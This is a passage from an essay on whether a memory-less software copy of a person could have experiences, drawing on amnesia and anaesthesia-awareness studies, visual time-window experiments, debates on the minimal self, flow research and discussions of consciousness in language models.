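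Five patients are too few to show how common the effect is. *Feelings Without Memory in Alzheimer Disease* (Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel, 2014) used the same method with 17 patients who probably had Alzheimer's disease and 17 healthy people. Four of the patients could recall nothing about the films. Discover's *The memory fades, the emotion remains* reports that all four still felt sad after the memory test, and that three still did half an hour later.

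Nobody knows how the feeling persists, but a lasting change in the body may be part of the explanation. If so, a non-recording copy could be miserable all afternoon because of something that happened in the morning and be unable to say what it was. For that to happen, its makers would have to simulate the slower processes behind moods, such as changes in hormones. Returning the copy to its saved state would remove the mood along with the memory.

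### Are people with amnesia stuck in time?

The psychologist Endel Tulving once asked K.C. what he would be doing the next day. After 15 seconds, K.C. said he didn't know and described his state of mind as "blank". He compared it to being told to find a chair in an empty room. Because of answers like these, some researchers concluded that people with episodic amnesia live in a permanent present. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* defends the related view that people depend on the hippocampus to be aware of a personal past and future.

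In *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014) argue that this conclusion rests on a shift in meaning. K.C. lacked "temporal consciousness" by definition if the phrase means reliving the past and picturing the future, but researchers then use it to mean a grasp of time in general, which he had. He said that nobody can change the past, that people can change the future "by doing different things", and that a future event won't always be in the future "because time moves on". He put 10 of 15 events from his life in the right order. He did not know about four of the other five, including accidents that had knocked him out.

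Craver and colleagues also describe a test of how K.C. chose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Most people will accept less to avoid waiting, and the longer the delay, the less they will accept. K.C. was offered rewards of $100 and $2,000 with delays of up to ten years, and his choices fell well within the range of the 18 people in the comparison group. He did not accept far less than other people, as he would have if he had cared only about the present, or always wait for the larger sum, as he would have if he had ignored time. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored in the lowest percentile for living for present pleasure.

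Three other amnesic people, D.G., D.A. and H.C., also made choices about delayed rewards that researchers could not distinguish from those of healthy people. Kwan's dissertation, *Individuals With Amnesia are not Stuck in Time*, covers tests of risky decisions as well as choices over time, in patients whose amnesia had various causes. *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia* reports that amnesic people can still put a story together.

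This evidence concerns what patients know and choose. It shows that K.C. could use information about time, but much less about how time felt to him. Similarly, he could define regret but couldn't name anything he regretted. Yet he was as prone as anyone to the Allais paradox, in which people give up some expected winnings for a guaranteed prize but stop doing so once both options are uncertain. One explanation is that people want to avoid regretting that they turned down a sure thing. Either K.C. felt something like this and couldn't describe it, or people can make these choices without feeling it.

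Wearing's diary is better evidence of how time can feel to someone with amnesia. He wrote repeatedly that he was now awake, as if for the first time, and in one entry he described his illness as "like death till now". In *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients*, Servais, Gérard and colleagues (2026) report similar episodes in three people at a hospital in Toulouse. Each had severe amnesia after the immune system inflamed the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. One man felt that he had just woken from a three-minute nap, and a woman said, "I feel like I'm re-existing today". Neither had been asleep, and all three patients were alert and could describe what they were experiencing.

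Amnesia doesn't usually have this effect. Servais and colleagues note that people with Alzheimer's disease or Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder linked to vitamin B1 deficiency, seldom describe such awakenings. H.M. did compare his state to "waking from a dream", but there is no evidence that the feeling came on suddenly. Craver and colleagues describe K.C. as calm and content, quite unlike Wearing. The Toulouse team suspects that the awakenings require sudden damage to a wider network than the hippocampus, but three cases are too few to establish this. A copy that stored no memories might therefore feel as settled as K.C. seemed to be, or it might keep feeling that it had only just become conscious.

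Wearing's entries also show how badly wrong people can be about their own past consciousness when they rely on memory. Each time he wrote, he believed he had been unconscious until that minute, although he had been awake all along and had written the same thing earlier in the day. His earlier entries were more reliable evidence of his past consciousness than his later beliefs.

### Answers from people under anaesthesia

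Anaesthetists often give surgical patients a muscle relaxant as well as the drugs that make them unconscious. The relaxant paralyses them, so a patient who woke during the operation could not tell anyone. The isolated forearm technique, which a doctor named Tunstall introduced in the 1970s, leaves one hand able to move. Pandit explains how it works in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (2025).

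1. The anaesthetist puts the patient under and inflates a cuff on one arm, which stops blood from reaching the forearm.
2. The anaesthetist injects the relaxant into the other arm. It paralyses the rest of the body but can't reach the isolated forearm.
3. Someone tells the patient to move the fingers or squeeze a hand.
4. If the patient responds, the same person can ask for a second squeeze to signal pain.

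Researchers say that a patient who responds has "connected consciousness", meaning awareness of the outside world. The technique can't detect disconnected consciousness, such as dreaming under anaesthesia.

Sanders and colleagues tested adults at six sites just after the anaesthetist had put a breathing tube into the windpipe (*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, 2017). Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues followed this with a larger study of younger patients (*Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, 2022; in print 2023). The figures used here for pain and recall in the larger study come from the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia 1 in 10 people may be conscious* (2022).

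| | Sanders and colleagues | Lennertz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 260 | 338, aged 18 to 40 |
| Patients who responded | 12 (4.6%) | 37 (11%) |
| Responders who signalled pain | 5 of 12 | about half |
| Patients who remembered afterwards | none of the 253 questioned | none, according to the lead author |

Earlier studies suggested that up to 37% of patients might respond after a painful stimulus. Sanders and colleagues found a much lower rate but consider their figure conservative. Whether forgotten pain matters morally is a separate question.

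Twelve responders are too few to show that such patients never remember. Even if one in five did, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the twelve remembered. If the researchers questioned all 49 responders across the two studies and none remembered anything, the true rate of recall is probably below about 6%.

Patients do sometimes remember being aware during surgery. Pandit cites a British national audit that found about one such case in 8,000 operations with a muscle relaxant, though other estimates are nearer one in 900. The response rate in the 2017 study was roughly 370 times the first figure and 40 times the second. These ratios are rough because the studies used different patients and methods, but they suggest that patients forget most episodes of awareness.

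To follow the command, a patient has to hear it, understand it and choose the right movement. We would take this as clear evidence of consciousness in someone who was not under anaesthesia. The second squeeze is stronger evidence, because the patient must use an agreed signal to report how they feel. In the 2017 study, half of the responders also showed signs of a bodily stress response, compared with 2.4% of the other patients.

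But a hand can move by chance. To check for this, Lennertz and colleagues sometimes gave patients a nonsense statement instead of a command. Thirteen patients responded only to the command and four only to the nonsense. If both were equally likely to make a hand move, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. This is weak evidence that most of the responses were real answers.

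Pandit raises a different doubt, which is that the technique may partly create the state it detects. The patients obey commands, but they rarely move the free hand on their own to raise the alarm, even during surgery. Patients who are just as lightly anaesthetised but have had no relaxant may jerk or grimace when the surgeon cuts, but he knows of no report that any of them obeyed a command. He proposes that partial paralysis itself rouses the brain. When the brain sends an instruction to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the cortex. If the muscles then fail to move, the expected sensations don't come back, and the mismatch activates the cortex. If he is right, the technique is a poor guide to how often ordinary patients are aware, but the people who responded could still have felt something.

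A sceptic can also object that the patients had access to the command without experiencing anything. That objection applies to almost any report, but it has more force here because the drugs put the brain in an unusual state and the patients cannot say afterwards what it was like. Still, some patients signalled pain, so it is reasonable to think that some of them suffered and then forgot. For a short time, their condition resembled that of a non-recording copy.

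### The theory that consciousness is a form of memory

In *Consciousness as a Memory System* (2022), Andrew Budson, Kenneth Richman and Elizabeth Kensinger argue that consciousness first evolved as part of episodic memory and only later took on other uses. As Servais and colleagues summarise the theory, the brain builds each conscious moment using processes much like those it uses to remember and imagine, combining current sensory input with knowledge, recent events and expectations. On this view, memory helps to produce experiences as well as preserve them.

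Budson, Richman and Kensinger don't think H.M. lost consciousness along with his memory, although their theory seems to imply that he should have. Madan (2023), in *Memory and Consciousness*, quotes them as accepting that consciousness in the ordinary sense "does not appear to be disrupted" by damage to the hippocampus. They can accept this because they include sensory, working and semantic memory in the same system and think the whole cortex contributes to it, so H.M. lost only part of the system.

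The amnesic patients are therefore consistent with the theory, but the theory gives little reason to deny experience to a non-recording copy. Its claim about evolution gives no further reason, because consciousness could have first evolved to serve episodic memory and still occur without it today. The theory does suggest that a system that couldn't retain anything for even a few seconds would have no experience, but none of these patients was in that condition.

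Madan argues that memory can also exist without consciousness. Some animals remember what happened, where and when, and he thinks they could use such memories without consciously recalling them. Budson, Richman and Kensinger would not call this true episodic memory, because they think episodic memory requires consciousness. The disagreement is partly about how to define "episodic memory".

The physiologist Alan McComas argues in a 2022 book that the hippocampus is necessary for consciousness, which he sees as a constantly changing series of short-term memories that the hippocampus generates. Servais and colleagues think this could explain the awakenings in Toulouse. In their view, damage to the hippocampus leaves each moment so weakly linked to the one before that it feels like a new beginning. But K.C. could still discuss time travel with a researcher after losing almost all of his hippocampus.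 McComas could reply that a little of it survived. Even so, K.C.'s case suggests that the hippocampus may help experience feel continuous but is not needed for experience itself.

### Experiences that nobody reports

All these patients kept working memory. When Tulving asked K.C. whether he remembered the question about tomorrow, K.C. repeated it correctly, even though 15 seconds of silence had passed before his first answer. Wearing had to keep a sentence in mind while he wrote it down, and the patients under anaesthesia had to retain a command long enough to obey it. These cases therefore support the possibility of experience in a copy that holds information for seconds and then loses it. They provide no evidence about a copy that can't hold information even that long, so they don't establish how brief an experience can be.

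Researchers are unlikely to find a patient who could fill this gap. A person must remember an experience long enough to report it, so someone with no working memory could not say they had felt anything, even if they had.

Researchers can also miss experiences by asking about them too late. *General Anesthesia*, a review of what anaesthesia can teach us about consciousness, points out that researchers usually question patients after they recover, which misses whatever the patients have forgotten. If Sanders and colleagues had used only their questionnaires, they would have counted no cases of awareness instead of twelve. Even the forearm technique misses patients who are dreaming, and it would miss any who hear the command but are too drowsy to respond.

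A simple calculation shows how little a missing memory can prove. Suppose that before questioning a patient, a doctor thinks it equally likely that she felt something during the operation and that she felt nothing. Suppose also that the drugs erase 95% of such experiences. If the patient remembers nothing, the probability that she felt something is

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49

If a patient remembers nothing of an operation, that should hardly change the doctor's mind about whether the patient felt something. But it gives her no new reason to think that the patient did, because a patient who felt nothing would also have nothing to remember. Only evidence from the time of the operation, such as a squeeze of the hand, could make it much more probable that the patient felt something.

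Such evidence would be easier to collect from a software copy. Engineers could question the copy while it ran and save its answers before deleting it or restoring its earlier state. The answers would survive even though the copy remembered nothing, but the engineers would still have to decide whether to believe them. They could also save the states of the copy's simulated neurons at every step and examine those even if the copy had no working memory and could not answer.

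## How brief can an experience be, and does it need a lasting self?

A copy without working memory could have only very short experiences, each too short to take in a whole sentence. Whether it could have any at all depends on how long an experience has to last. Most of the human evidence on this comes from vision.

### The specious present

A person looking at a clock can see the second hand move, but only notices later that the hour hand has moved. To see movement, it seems, a person must be aware of a short stretch of time as a whole. Philosophers call this stretch the specious present, a term the psychologist William James made famous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness*, he contrasted it with the strict present, which has no duration. Estimates of the specious present's length range from a fraction of a second to several seconds.

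The encyclopedia describes three models of how this works. On the cinematic model, a stream of consciousness is a series of momentary states, like the frames of a film. The retentional model also has momentary states, but each one represents a short stretch of time. The philosopher Edmund Husserl held a view of this kind. *Time Perception*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains that he thought people are aware of what is strictly present, what has just passed and what is about to happen. Someone listening to a tune hears the third note, is still aware of the second as just gone, and expects a fourth.

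On the extensional model, an experience takes time, so it can contain change. The philosopher Barry Dainton adds that each phase of a stream of consciousness is experienced together with the phases next to it. Only neighbouring phases have to be experienced together, so a stream could run for hours even if no single experience in it lasted longer than about a second.

None of the three models requires lasting memory. A listener is aware of the second note as part of hearing the tune, not by recalling it as she might recall last year's concert. A non-recording copy could therefore hear a melody or see a hand waving, if its processing kept some trace of the last fraction of a second. A copy frozen at a single instant could be in a conscious state on the first two models, but not on the extensional model, because it treats an instant as too short to contain any experience.

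### An experiment with moving lines

Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, measured how long the visual system keeps combining what it receives. They showed people a vertical line in the middle of a screen for 20 milliseconds. Pairs of lines then appeared on either side, one pair every 40 milliseconds, each pair further out than the last. Viewers saw two streams of lines moving apart but didn't see the central line, because the later lines masked it.

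In some trials, the lower half of the central line was slightly to the left or right of the upper half. Viewers couldn't see this line, but every line in the stream then seemed to have the same offset. They watched one stream and pressed a button to report the direction of the offset. The researchers had first adjusted its size until each viewer got the direction right about 75% of the time.

The researchers then gave one of the later lines a kink in the opposite direction. When that line appeared 290 or 450 milliseconds after the central line, the two kinks cancelled out, and viewers answered left and right about equally often. At 570 milliseconds the kinks no longer merged, and viewers reported the later one.

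The researchers then explained the display to the same ten people and asked them to report only the first kink. Nobody could do it with a gap of 290 milliseconds, but about half could with a gap of 450 milliseconds.

A test with three kinks suggests that closeness in time does not by itself determine whether kinks merge. A kink at 330 milliseconds merged with the one in the central line but not with a third at 490 milliseconds, which was much closer to it in time. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues conclude that vision works in separate windows, and that kinks merge only if they fall within the same one. The first window seems to open when the display starts, because viewers could still report the kinks at 330 and 490 milliseconds separately when the central line was straight.

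The experiment supports a model that Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski had proposed in *Time Slices* (2016). They think the brain first analyses a scene unconsciously, for up to about 400 milliseconds, and then all the scene's features become conscious at once. In one illusion they cite, a disc of one colour flashes on a screen, followed by a disc of another colour a short distance away. People see a single disc that moves and changes colour partway across. The brain can't have produced the change of colour before the second disc appeared, so it must have put the experience together afterwards.

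In another experiment they describe, two lines with opposite kinks were flashed one after the other in the same place within 60 milliseconds, and people saw them as a single line. Even 400 milliseconds later, a magnetic pulse to the back of the head could still change which kink influenced their reports more.

Herzog and colleagues compare perception to a digital watch, which constantly counts the vibrations of its crystal but changes its display only once a minute. On their model, the brain records something's duration in much the same way as its colour. A line that appears for 50 milliseconds gets the label "50 milliseconds", but the experience of seeing it need not last that long. Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig (2020) review more recent experiments and defend the same model in *All in Good Time*. A review of their paper in Inference (2022) puts the delay before conscious perception at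 up to half a second.

Brain recordings also show two stages. In *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 18 people watching similar streams of lines. About 200 milliseconds after a kink appeared, a computer could detect it from activity mainly at the back of the head, and the timing of the signal showed which line had carried it, though the viewers could not tell which line it was. A second pattern, further forward on the head, appeared 400 to 600 milliseconds after the stream began and was associated with the merged kink that people reported. Menétrey and colleagues think the change between the patterns marks the shift from unconscious to conscious processing. But people were also preparing their answers by then, so the second pattern might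 have more to do with reporting an experience than with having it.

### Unfelt, or felt and forgotten?

Herzog and colleagues assume that viewers never experience the separate kinks. But viewers might see each kink for a few hundredths of a second and forget it before they can answer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Marcel Kinsbourne raised this problem about the disc that changes colour. The brain might edit the scene before it becomes conscious or edit the memory immediately afterwards, and people would describe the disc the same way in either case. Dennett and Kinsbourne concluded that, at such short intervals, there is no fact about which happened.

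These experiments measure how far apart two events must be for people to report them separately. Even if there is a fact of the matter, that measurement doesn't establish how short an experience can be.

*Time Slices* also says that experimenters can't measure how long a conscious percept lasts. It might last until the next one replaces it, or only for an instant, with no experience in between. In the second case, ordinary waking life could be a series of brief experiences separated by gaps that nobody notices.

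Other researchers doubt that perception comes in separate steps, and some have tried to explain the same illusions with a window that slides smoothly through time. Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019) reply in *Building perception block by block* that a sliding window can't account for the apparent movement of the disc. Hogendoorn (2021) suggests that the brain represents a timeline rather than a single point, and uses later signals to revise its record of earlier moments. White (2020), in *The perceived present*, holds that the present we perceive is a body of information that the brain has marked as "present", rather than a moment. According to *Time consciousness*, processes that take 200 to 300 milliseconds are too brief to be the moment that people experience.

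The evidence therefore sets no minimum length for an experience. If the two-stage model is right, though, an emulation that ran for only 50 milliseconds of simulated time probably could not become conscious of anything new it was shown. It might still have an experience if its makers scanned the original brain just as a percept was about to form.

### Slowing and pausing a copy

If a computer ran an emulation at one thousandth of normal speed, an episode that takes a brain 300 milliseconds would take five minutes. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, it would take about 36 seconds. The simulated neurons would exchange the same signals in the same order, and if the copy estimated how long the episode had lasted, it would say about a third of a second. Its makers would also have to slow down its surroundings, because a two-second sentence spoken at normal speed would last only two milliseconds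 of the copy's own time.

The windows in the line experiment would probably stretch by the same factor. The title of a 2023 paper, *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration of unconscious visual feature integration*, states a finding that points this way. If a window closes when the brain has finished a certain amount of work, and not after a fixed time, it will stay open longer in a slower machine.

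Suppose the operators pause the copy overnight, halfway through the episode. If experience depends only on the order of the computation, the pause makes no difference to the copy, because the order stays the same. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, makes a similar point about language models in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025). These models produce text in small pieces called tokens, with a separate computation for each. He notes that a pause between two tokens, however long, doesn't affect what the model eventually writes.

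It is harder to say whether the copy has experienced anything by the evening. On the two-stage model, it may have done only unconscious work on whatever it was looking at, and would see it when the program restarted the next morning. If the operators never restarted the program, the copy would never see it. On the extensional model, the first 150 milliseconds might already have been a short experience. So two people could agree that the right computation is enough for consciousness and still disagree about whether the stopped program had experienced anything.

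Shanahan notes that, in practice, nobody can pause a living brain in the middle of an action. If a child's brain stopped while she was catching a ball, the ball would keep moving. Someone who thinks experience consists in this kind of unbroken physical activity will say that pausing the program ends one process and restarting it begins another.

But anyone who holds this view has to explain which interruptions matter. A digital processor works in steps, and an ordinary computer switches between programs many times a second, so an emulation running on one would constantly stop and start. If these gaps do no harm, it is hard to see why a gap of one night should. If every gap matters, then the emulation was never conscious, and pausing it doesn't end any experience.

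In a September 2026 preprint, *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, Khadangi suggests a different dividing line. A process can be a subject of experience only if it selects among alternatives and its selections affect the conditions under which it makes later ones. These effects must stay within one unbroken chain of physical causes, but Khadangi explicitly says they need not be permanent or involve long-term learning. A trace in working memory would be enough, so a non-recording copy could qualify. The proposal rules out a state with no duration, because one event has to affect a later one.

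Under this criterion, a program that operators pause and resume is still the same process, but shutting it down and building a new process from a saved file breaks the chain. Khadangi tested such a break with language models. In 12 trials, the original process ended before a new one started from the saved record, and the new process matched a reference run exactly, including the model's internal states. The break might affect an experience, but it changed nothing Khadangi measured. Khadangi acknowledges that the tests provide no evidence of consciousness in the models, and presents the link between such continuity and experience as a conjecture.

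I doubt that the difference between pausing a program and saving it to a file can determine whether a subject survives. A paused program exists only as electrical charges in memory chips, which record its last state just as a saved file does. The file, like those charges, is an effect of the earlier process and a cause of the later one. Khadangi would have to explain why one form of storage preserves a subject while the other ends it.

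### Does every experience include a self?

An experience that lasts a third of a second leaves no time to think about one's life, but the philosopher Dan Zahavi argues that it can still include a self of the most basic kind. When a woman sees a red apple, the experience is present to her as her own from the start, without her having to work out whose it is. Zahavi calls this the minimal self. It needs no name, life story or memory of yesterday, and he thinks every conscious experience includes it.

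Millière and Newen (2022), in *Selfless Memories*, think that some experiences may not need a lasting self. They quote a person who, after taking psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, described losing all memories, any sense of having a body and the feeling of being located anywhere, and called this "a totally blank slate of experience". Another, who had taken the drug 5-MeO-DMT, reported having been "absolutely nothing but a sensory perceiver". A patient with severe depersonalisation, a disorder in which people feel detached from themselves, said that thoughts and emotions no longer seemed to belong to anyone. Some people report similar states in deep meditation, and many lose track of themselves for a while in an absorbing task.

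People who describe these states sometimes say that they did not exist at the time. Millière and Newen suggest they mean that they were not aware of themselves. If Mary says "When I was meditating, I did not exist", this can't be literally true, because she had to exist to meditate. On their reading, a selfless experience still has a subject, but the subject has no sense of herself.

### Remembering a state that had no self in it

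In 2003 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger objected that such reports seem to contradict themselves, because it is unclear how anyone could later remember an experience as their own if there was no self in it. The objection assumes that a person can accurately remember an experience as hers only if she was aware of herself at the time. The Buddhist philosophers Dignāga and Dharmakīrti made a related argument about fourteen centuries earlier.

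Millière and Newen reject this assumption because remembering is more than playing back a recording. They divide it into three steps.

1. Something reminds the person of the episode and brings back the gist of it.
2. The brain fills out the gist with other things the person knows and builds a scene.
3. The person describes the scene.

The sense that "this happened to me" may arise only when an experience is remembered. If so, a woman could have an experience without any awareness of herself, store the gist of it, and later remember it correctly as something that happened to her.

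The case of a man known as R.B. suggests that this sense of ownership is separate from the rest of a memory. After a head injury, he could recall scenes from his earlier life in vivid detail and knew that he had been there, but they felt like events in someone else's life. Conversely, Millière and Newen propose that after an experience without a sense of self, the brain can add a feeling of ownership that the episode originally lacked.

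A critic could ask how the brain identifies the episode as this person's if nothing in the episode marks it as hers. Millière and Newen answer that the brain keeps track of where its memories come from. People can often remember making up a scene they imagined, but they have no such memory for a scene they lived through. An episode without a sense of self also has a place in a sequence of events. The psilocybin user remembered losing the sense of self piece by piece beforehand and regaining it the same way afterwards.

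This is a good answer to Metzinger's objection, but it shows only that the reports could be accurate. Many of the reports come from an online database where people describe their drug experiences, and a drug that removes someone's sense of self may also disturb their memory. Millière and Newen point out that careful interviews can reduce the risk of invented details.

Zahavi could also accept the reports and say that they are compatible with a minimal self. The person who was "nothing but a sensory perceiver" was still perceiving, and the perceptions were present only to that person. If this is all the minimal self amounts to, no report could count against it, because every report of an experience implies that someone had it. But Zahavi would then be claiming little more than that every experience has a subject, which Millière and Newen already accept.

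Neither view requires a software copy to know who it is before it can feel anything. If Zahavi is right, a copy that had experiences but no past would also have a minimal self, whereas Millière and Newen's view allows that it might have experiences without one.

The dispute affects what a copy could tell us. A person can report a state without a sense of self because they remember what came before and after it. A copy with no memories of a past could not place the state between a before and an after, and a copy that could not form lasting new memories could do so for only a few seconds. During the state, neither copy would have any reason to use the word "I".

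### Selves that last only a moment

The philosopher Galen Strawson thinks that all of us are made up of successive, short-lived selves. He accepts that a human being lasts for decades, but he uses "self" to mean an inner subject of experience. He argues that such a subject exists only as long as an unbroken period of experience, which he takes to be short. In a 1997 paper, he compared these selves to pearls on a string.

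Strawson's view fits his description of consciousness as "always shooting off, fuzzing, shorting out, spurting and stalling" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness*). He finds James's metaphor of a stream inept. The line experiments suggest that what a person sees may change in steps, but one subject could still see all of it, so they don't show that Strawson is right. He relies largely on how his own mental life seems to him, and other people say that theirs flows.

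If he is right, a copy without a past has the same kind of self as everyone else. A person's momentary selves inherit memories from earlier ones and the copy's do not, but each would be a complete subject while it lasted. This leaves open how much it matters that one self replaces another, a question close to Derek Parfit's about what matters in survival.

One can also hold that selves do last and that people with amnesia keep theirs. A woman who forgets her wedding was still there, because her memory gives her knowledge of her past but doesn't create it. On this view, amnesia likewise removes much of what a person knows about their self without removing the self. If being a self means being aware of oneself as a subject now, even very severe amnesia could leave the self intact.

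This argument shows that losing the ability to understand one's life as a story is different from ceasing to be a subject. Amnesia clearly damages the narrative self, because people need to know about their past to understand their lives in this way. But a copy that may have no past of its own could still be a subject now. The argument will not convince everyone, since John Locke held that a person extends only as far back as their consciousness of past thoughts and actions, which means that memory helps determine who someone is.

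### Flickers and beads

The idea of a momentary subject has recently come up in discussions of language models. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), the philosopher Jonathan Birch considers what he calls the flicker hypothesis, which is that any experience a language model had might come in brief flickers tied to separate bursts of processing. There would then be no lasting subject behind the friendly character that a user seems to be talking to. Birch takes this possibility seriously but does not claim that the flickers exist.

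Shanahan asks how we might talk about time and selfhood in a language model if we ever came to call it conscious. He starts with James, who compared a consciousness with no sense of past or future to a glow-worm's spark, lighting only the point it covers. A language model seems similar in that it works in separate steps, but Shanahan points out that each step uses the conversation so far to predict what comes next. Nothing in the model's design rules out something like Husserl's awareness of what has just passed and what is about to come. The same reasoning applies to an emulation that runs in steps, because the state of its simulated neurons carries traces of the previous moment.

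Shanahan also borrows James's image of experience as a string of beads, which James himself rejected. In an animal, each bead would closely resemble the one before, because the animal moves smoothly through a stable world. A language model receives a series of tokens that need not resemble one another, so its beads would be a random mixture of colours. People notice change against a background that stays the same. Without such a background, Shanahan suggests, the model's experience would not include change as we know it.

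Selfhood would be just as fragmented. The word "I" in a model's output could refer to the trained model, to the process running on a company's computers, or to a single conversation. A self that belonged to one conversation would begin with it, exist briefly each time the user wrote something, and lie dormant in between. Shanahan does not think there is a hidden fact about which of these is the real self. He looks for ways of speaking that make sense, and he calls the results poetic and not literal truths. He limits his discussion to chatbots like those of early 2024, without memory across conversations or the ability to use tools.

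The operators of a software copy of a person could pause it between any two steps, as they can a language model. But if they gave it a simulated body in a stable world, what it saw and felt at one moment would closely resemble what it had seen and felt just before. Any series of brief experiences it had would then be much more like an animal's, and it could notice a change even if it forgot the change a few seconds later.

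## How does a memory-less mind compare with a person absorbed in a simple task?

A woman playing a fast video game may go several minutes without thinking about her job, her plans or what she did yesterday. If her experience is still vivid, a software copy with no such things to think about might have vivid experience too. Absorbed people are useful evidence because they can describe the state afterwards, which patients with severe amnesia usually can't. But they can describe it only because they have the memory that the copy lacks.

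### Sorting pictures at speed

In 2006, Ilan Goldberg, Michal Harel and Rafael Malach of the Weizmann Institute in Israel studied what happens in the brain when people lose themselves in a task. They scanned nine people with functional MRI, according to Scientific American's *Lost in the Moment*. In one condition, participants rapidly sorted pictures into categories, and in another they judged the emotional effect of each of the same pictures. The team made a similar comparison with sounds, where one task was to pick out pieces of music that included a trumpet, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Lost in Thought* (2006).

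Malach reports in *The role of Prefrontal cortex in conscious perception* that when participants judged the pictures' emotional effect, activity rose in a region on the inner side of the prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead. When they switched to fast sorting, activity there fell below baseline, while visual and motor areas became much more active. *Perception without a Perceiver*, an interview (Malach and Josipovic, 2006), describes the two networks as entirely separate.

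Many theories of perception hold that the back of the brain represents a picture, and that a person sees it consciously only when frontal areas inspect or interpret that representation. If so, the frontal areas that deal with the self should be active when perception is most vivid. Their activity fell instead, so Malach concludes that people use these areas to reflect on an experience and tell others about it, but can have the experience without them.

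People resting in a scanner tend to daydream about themselves, which keeps the same region fairly active. A drop below the resting level may therefore mean only that participants were thinking about themselves less than they do at rest. Other regions may also support self-awareness. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula*, describe self-awareness that survived extensive damage to the medial prefrontal cortex and two other areas on both sides of the brain. If self-awareness can survive such damage, a temporary dip in activity is weak evidence that it has stopped.

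Malach told Josipovic that the result was not conclusive for the whole prefrontal cortex, because his team had examined only the areas most likely to act as an observer. His later review includes scans in which small prefrontal areas respond while people simply watch a film. He thinks such areas mainly do something else, and cites recordings from 4,400 brain sites in 43 patients who were watching for repeated pictures. Most of the prefrontal sites responded more strongly when the patients pressed a button to report a repeat than when they only looked. Damage to the frontal lobes doesn't usually take away sight, whereas damage to particular visual areas can stop people recognising faces or seeing motion.

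There is fairly good evidence that people can see vividly without examining their own minds. The evidence that they lose all sense of self is much weaker, but a copy without a past could resemble them even if it kept some sense of self.

### What happens in flow

Flow is a state of complete absorption in an activity, in which people often lose track of time and stop thinking about themselves. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi introduced the idea in the 1970s. Flow tends to arise when a task is about as hard as the person can manage.

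In 2014, Martin Ulrich and colleagues tried to produce this kind of absorption in a brain scanner, in an experiment described in *Enhanced functional connectivity between the default mode network and executive control network* (Barnett and Vasiu, 2026). Twenty-seven people did mental arithmetic that was too easy, too hard, or continuously adjusted to their ability. Blood flow in the medial prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, which is involved in emotional arousal, was lower in the adjusted condition than in the other two. Blood flow in part of the left frontal lobe and the putamen, a structure deep in the brain, was higher. A later study by the same group, with 23 men and blocks of arithmetic as short as 30 seconds, gave similar results.

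The review *Peripheral-physiological and neural correlates of the flow experience while playing video games* reports that the more flow people felt in the 2014 study, the further activity fell in both the medial prefrontal cortex and the amygdala. In Ulrich's own analysis, the link was statistically significant for the amygdala but only approached significance for the medial prefrontal cortex. *Role of the right anterior insula for the emergence of flow* explains that researchers define flow in these experiments by comparison with boredom and overload. The experiments can therefore show that absorbed people have less self-related activity than bored people, but not that they have none.

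Researchers disagree about the rest of the prefrontal cortex. According to the transient hypofrontality theory, much of it becomes less active during flow, which lets practised skills run without interference. Barnett and Vasiu cite a study of 32 jazz guitarists whose electrical brain activity was lower at the front of the head during the improvisations in which they felt most flow. A rival theory holds that flow comes from closer coordination between the brain's control and reward networks. *Video games as stimuli in neuroimaging studies* describes supporting research in which a well-matched level of difficulty raised activity in the outer part of the prefrontal cortex and strengthened its connection with the putamen. The findings may conflict partly because a practised guitarist probably needs less deliberate control than someone doing unfamiliar sums.

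Barnett and Vasiu propose a third account, in which the network active during daydreaming works together with the one that controls attention. They base it on nine studies, but at least one of these did not induce flow and instead scanned people at rest, relating their brain connections to how creative they were. Another studied people thinking up creative ideas, which isn't the same as being in flow. Barnett and Vasiu also call for larger samples. The drop in medial prefrontal activity is the most consistent finding and the one that matters most for the comparison with a copy.

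In Ulrich's experiment, the easy sums bored participants, and the self-related region was more active than during flow. A simple task therefore absorbs people only if something else makes it demanding, such as the speed at which Goldberg's participants had to sort pictures. Someone folding napkins at her own pace is more likely to be thinking about other things, such as her weekend.

Absorbed people also rely heavily on what they have learned. Parvizi-Wayne, Sandved-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Forgetting ourselves in flow*, start with the puzzle that people in flow report losing self-awareness while acting with obvious skill and purpose. A guitarist may forget herself during a solo, but she can play it only because she has practised for years.

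### The driver who "comes to"

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong described a person who drives a long way without a break and suddenly "comes to", with no idea of what he has been doing (quoted in Futility Closet, 2019). The driver kept the car on the road and perhaps used the brake and clutch, so he must have perceived the road. In Armstrong's account, he was aware of the road but not aware of that awareness.

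This leaves open whether seeing the road was like anything for him. There are three ways to understand what happened.

- He had no experience of the road. His brain used visual information to steer, but there was nothing it was like for him to see where he was going.
- He had experience that he did not notice. The road looked a certain way to him, but he was never aware of seeing it.
- He had ordinary experience and forgot it. At each moment he was aware of seeing the road, but he lost the memory soon afterwards.

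The driver resembles a non-recording copy only if he had an experience and then forgot it. If he had no experience, his case shows that a system can do something quite complicated without feeling anything.

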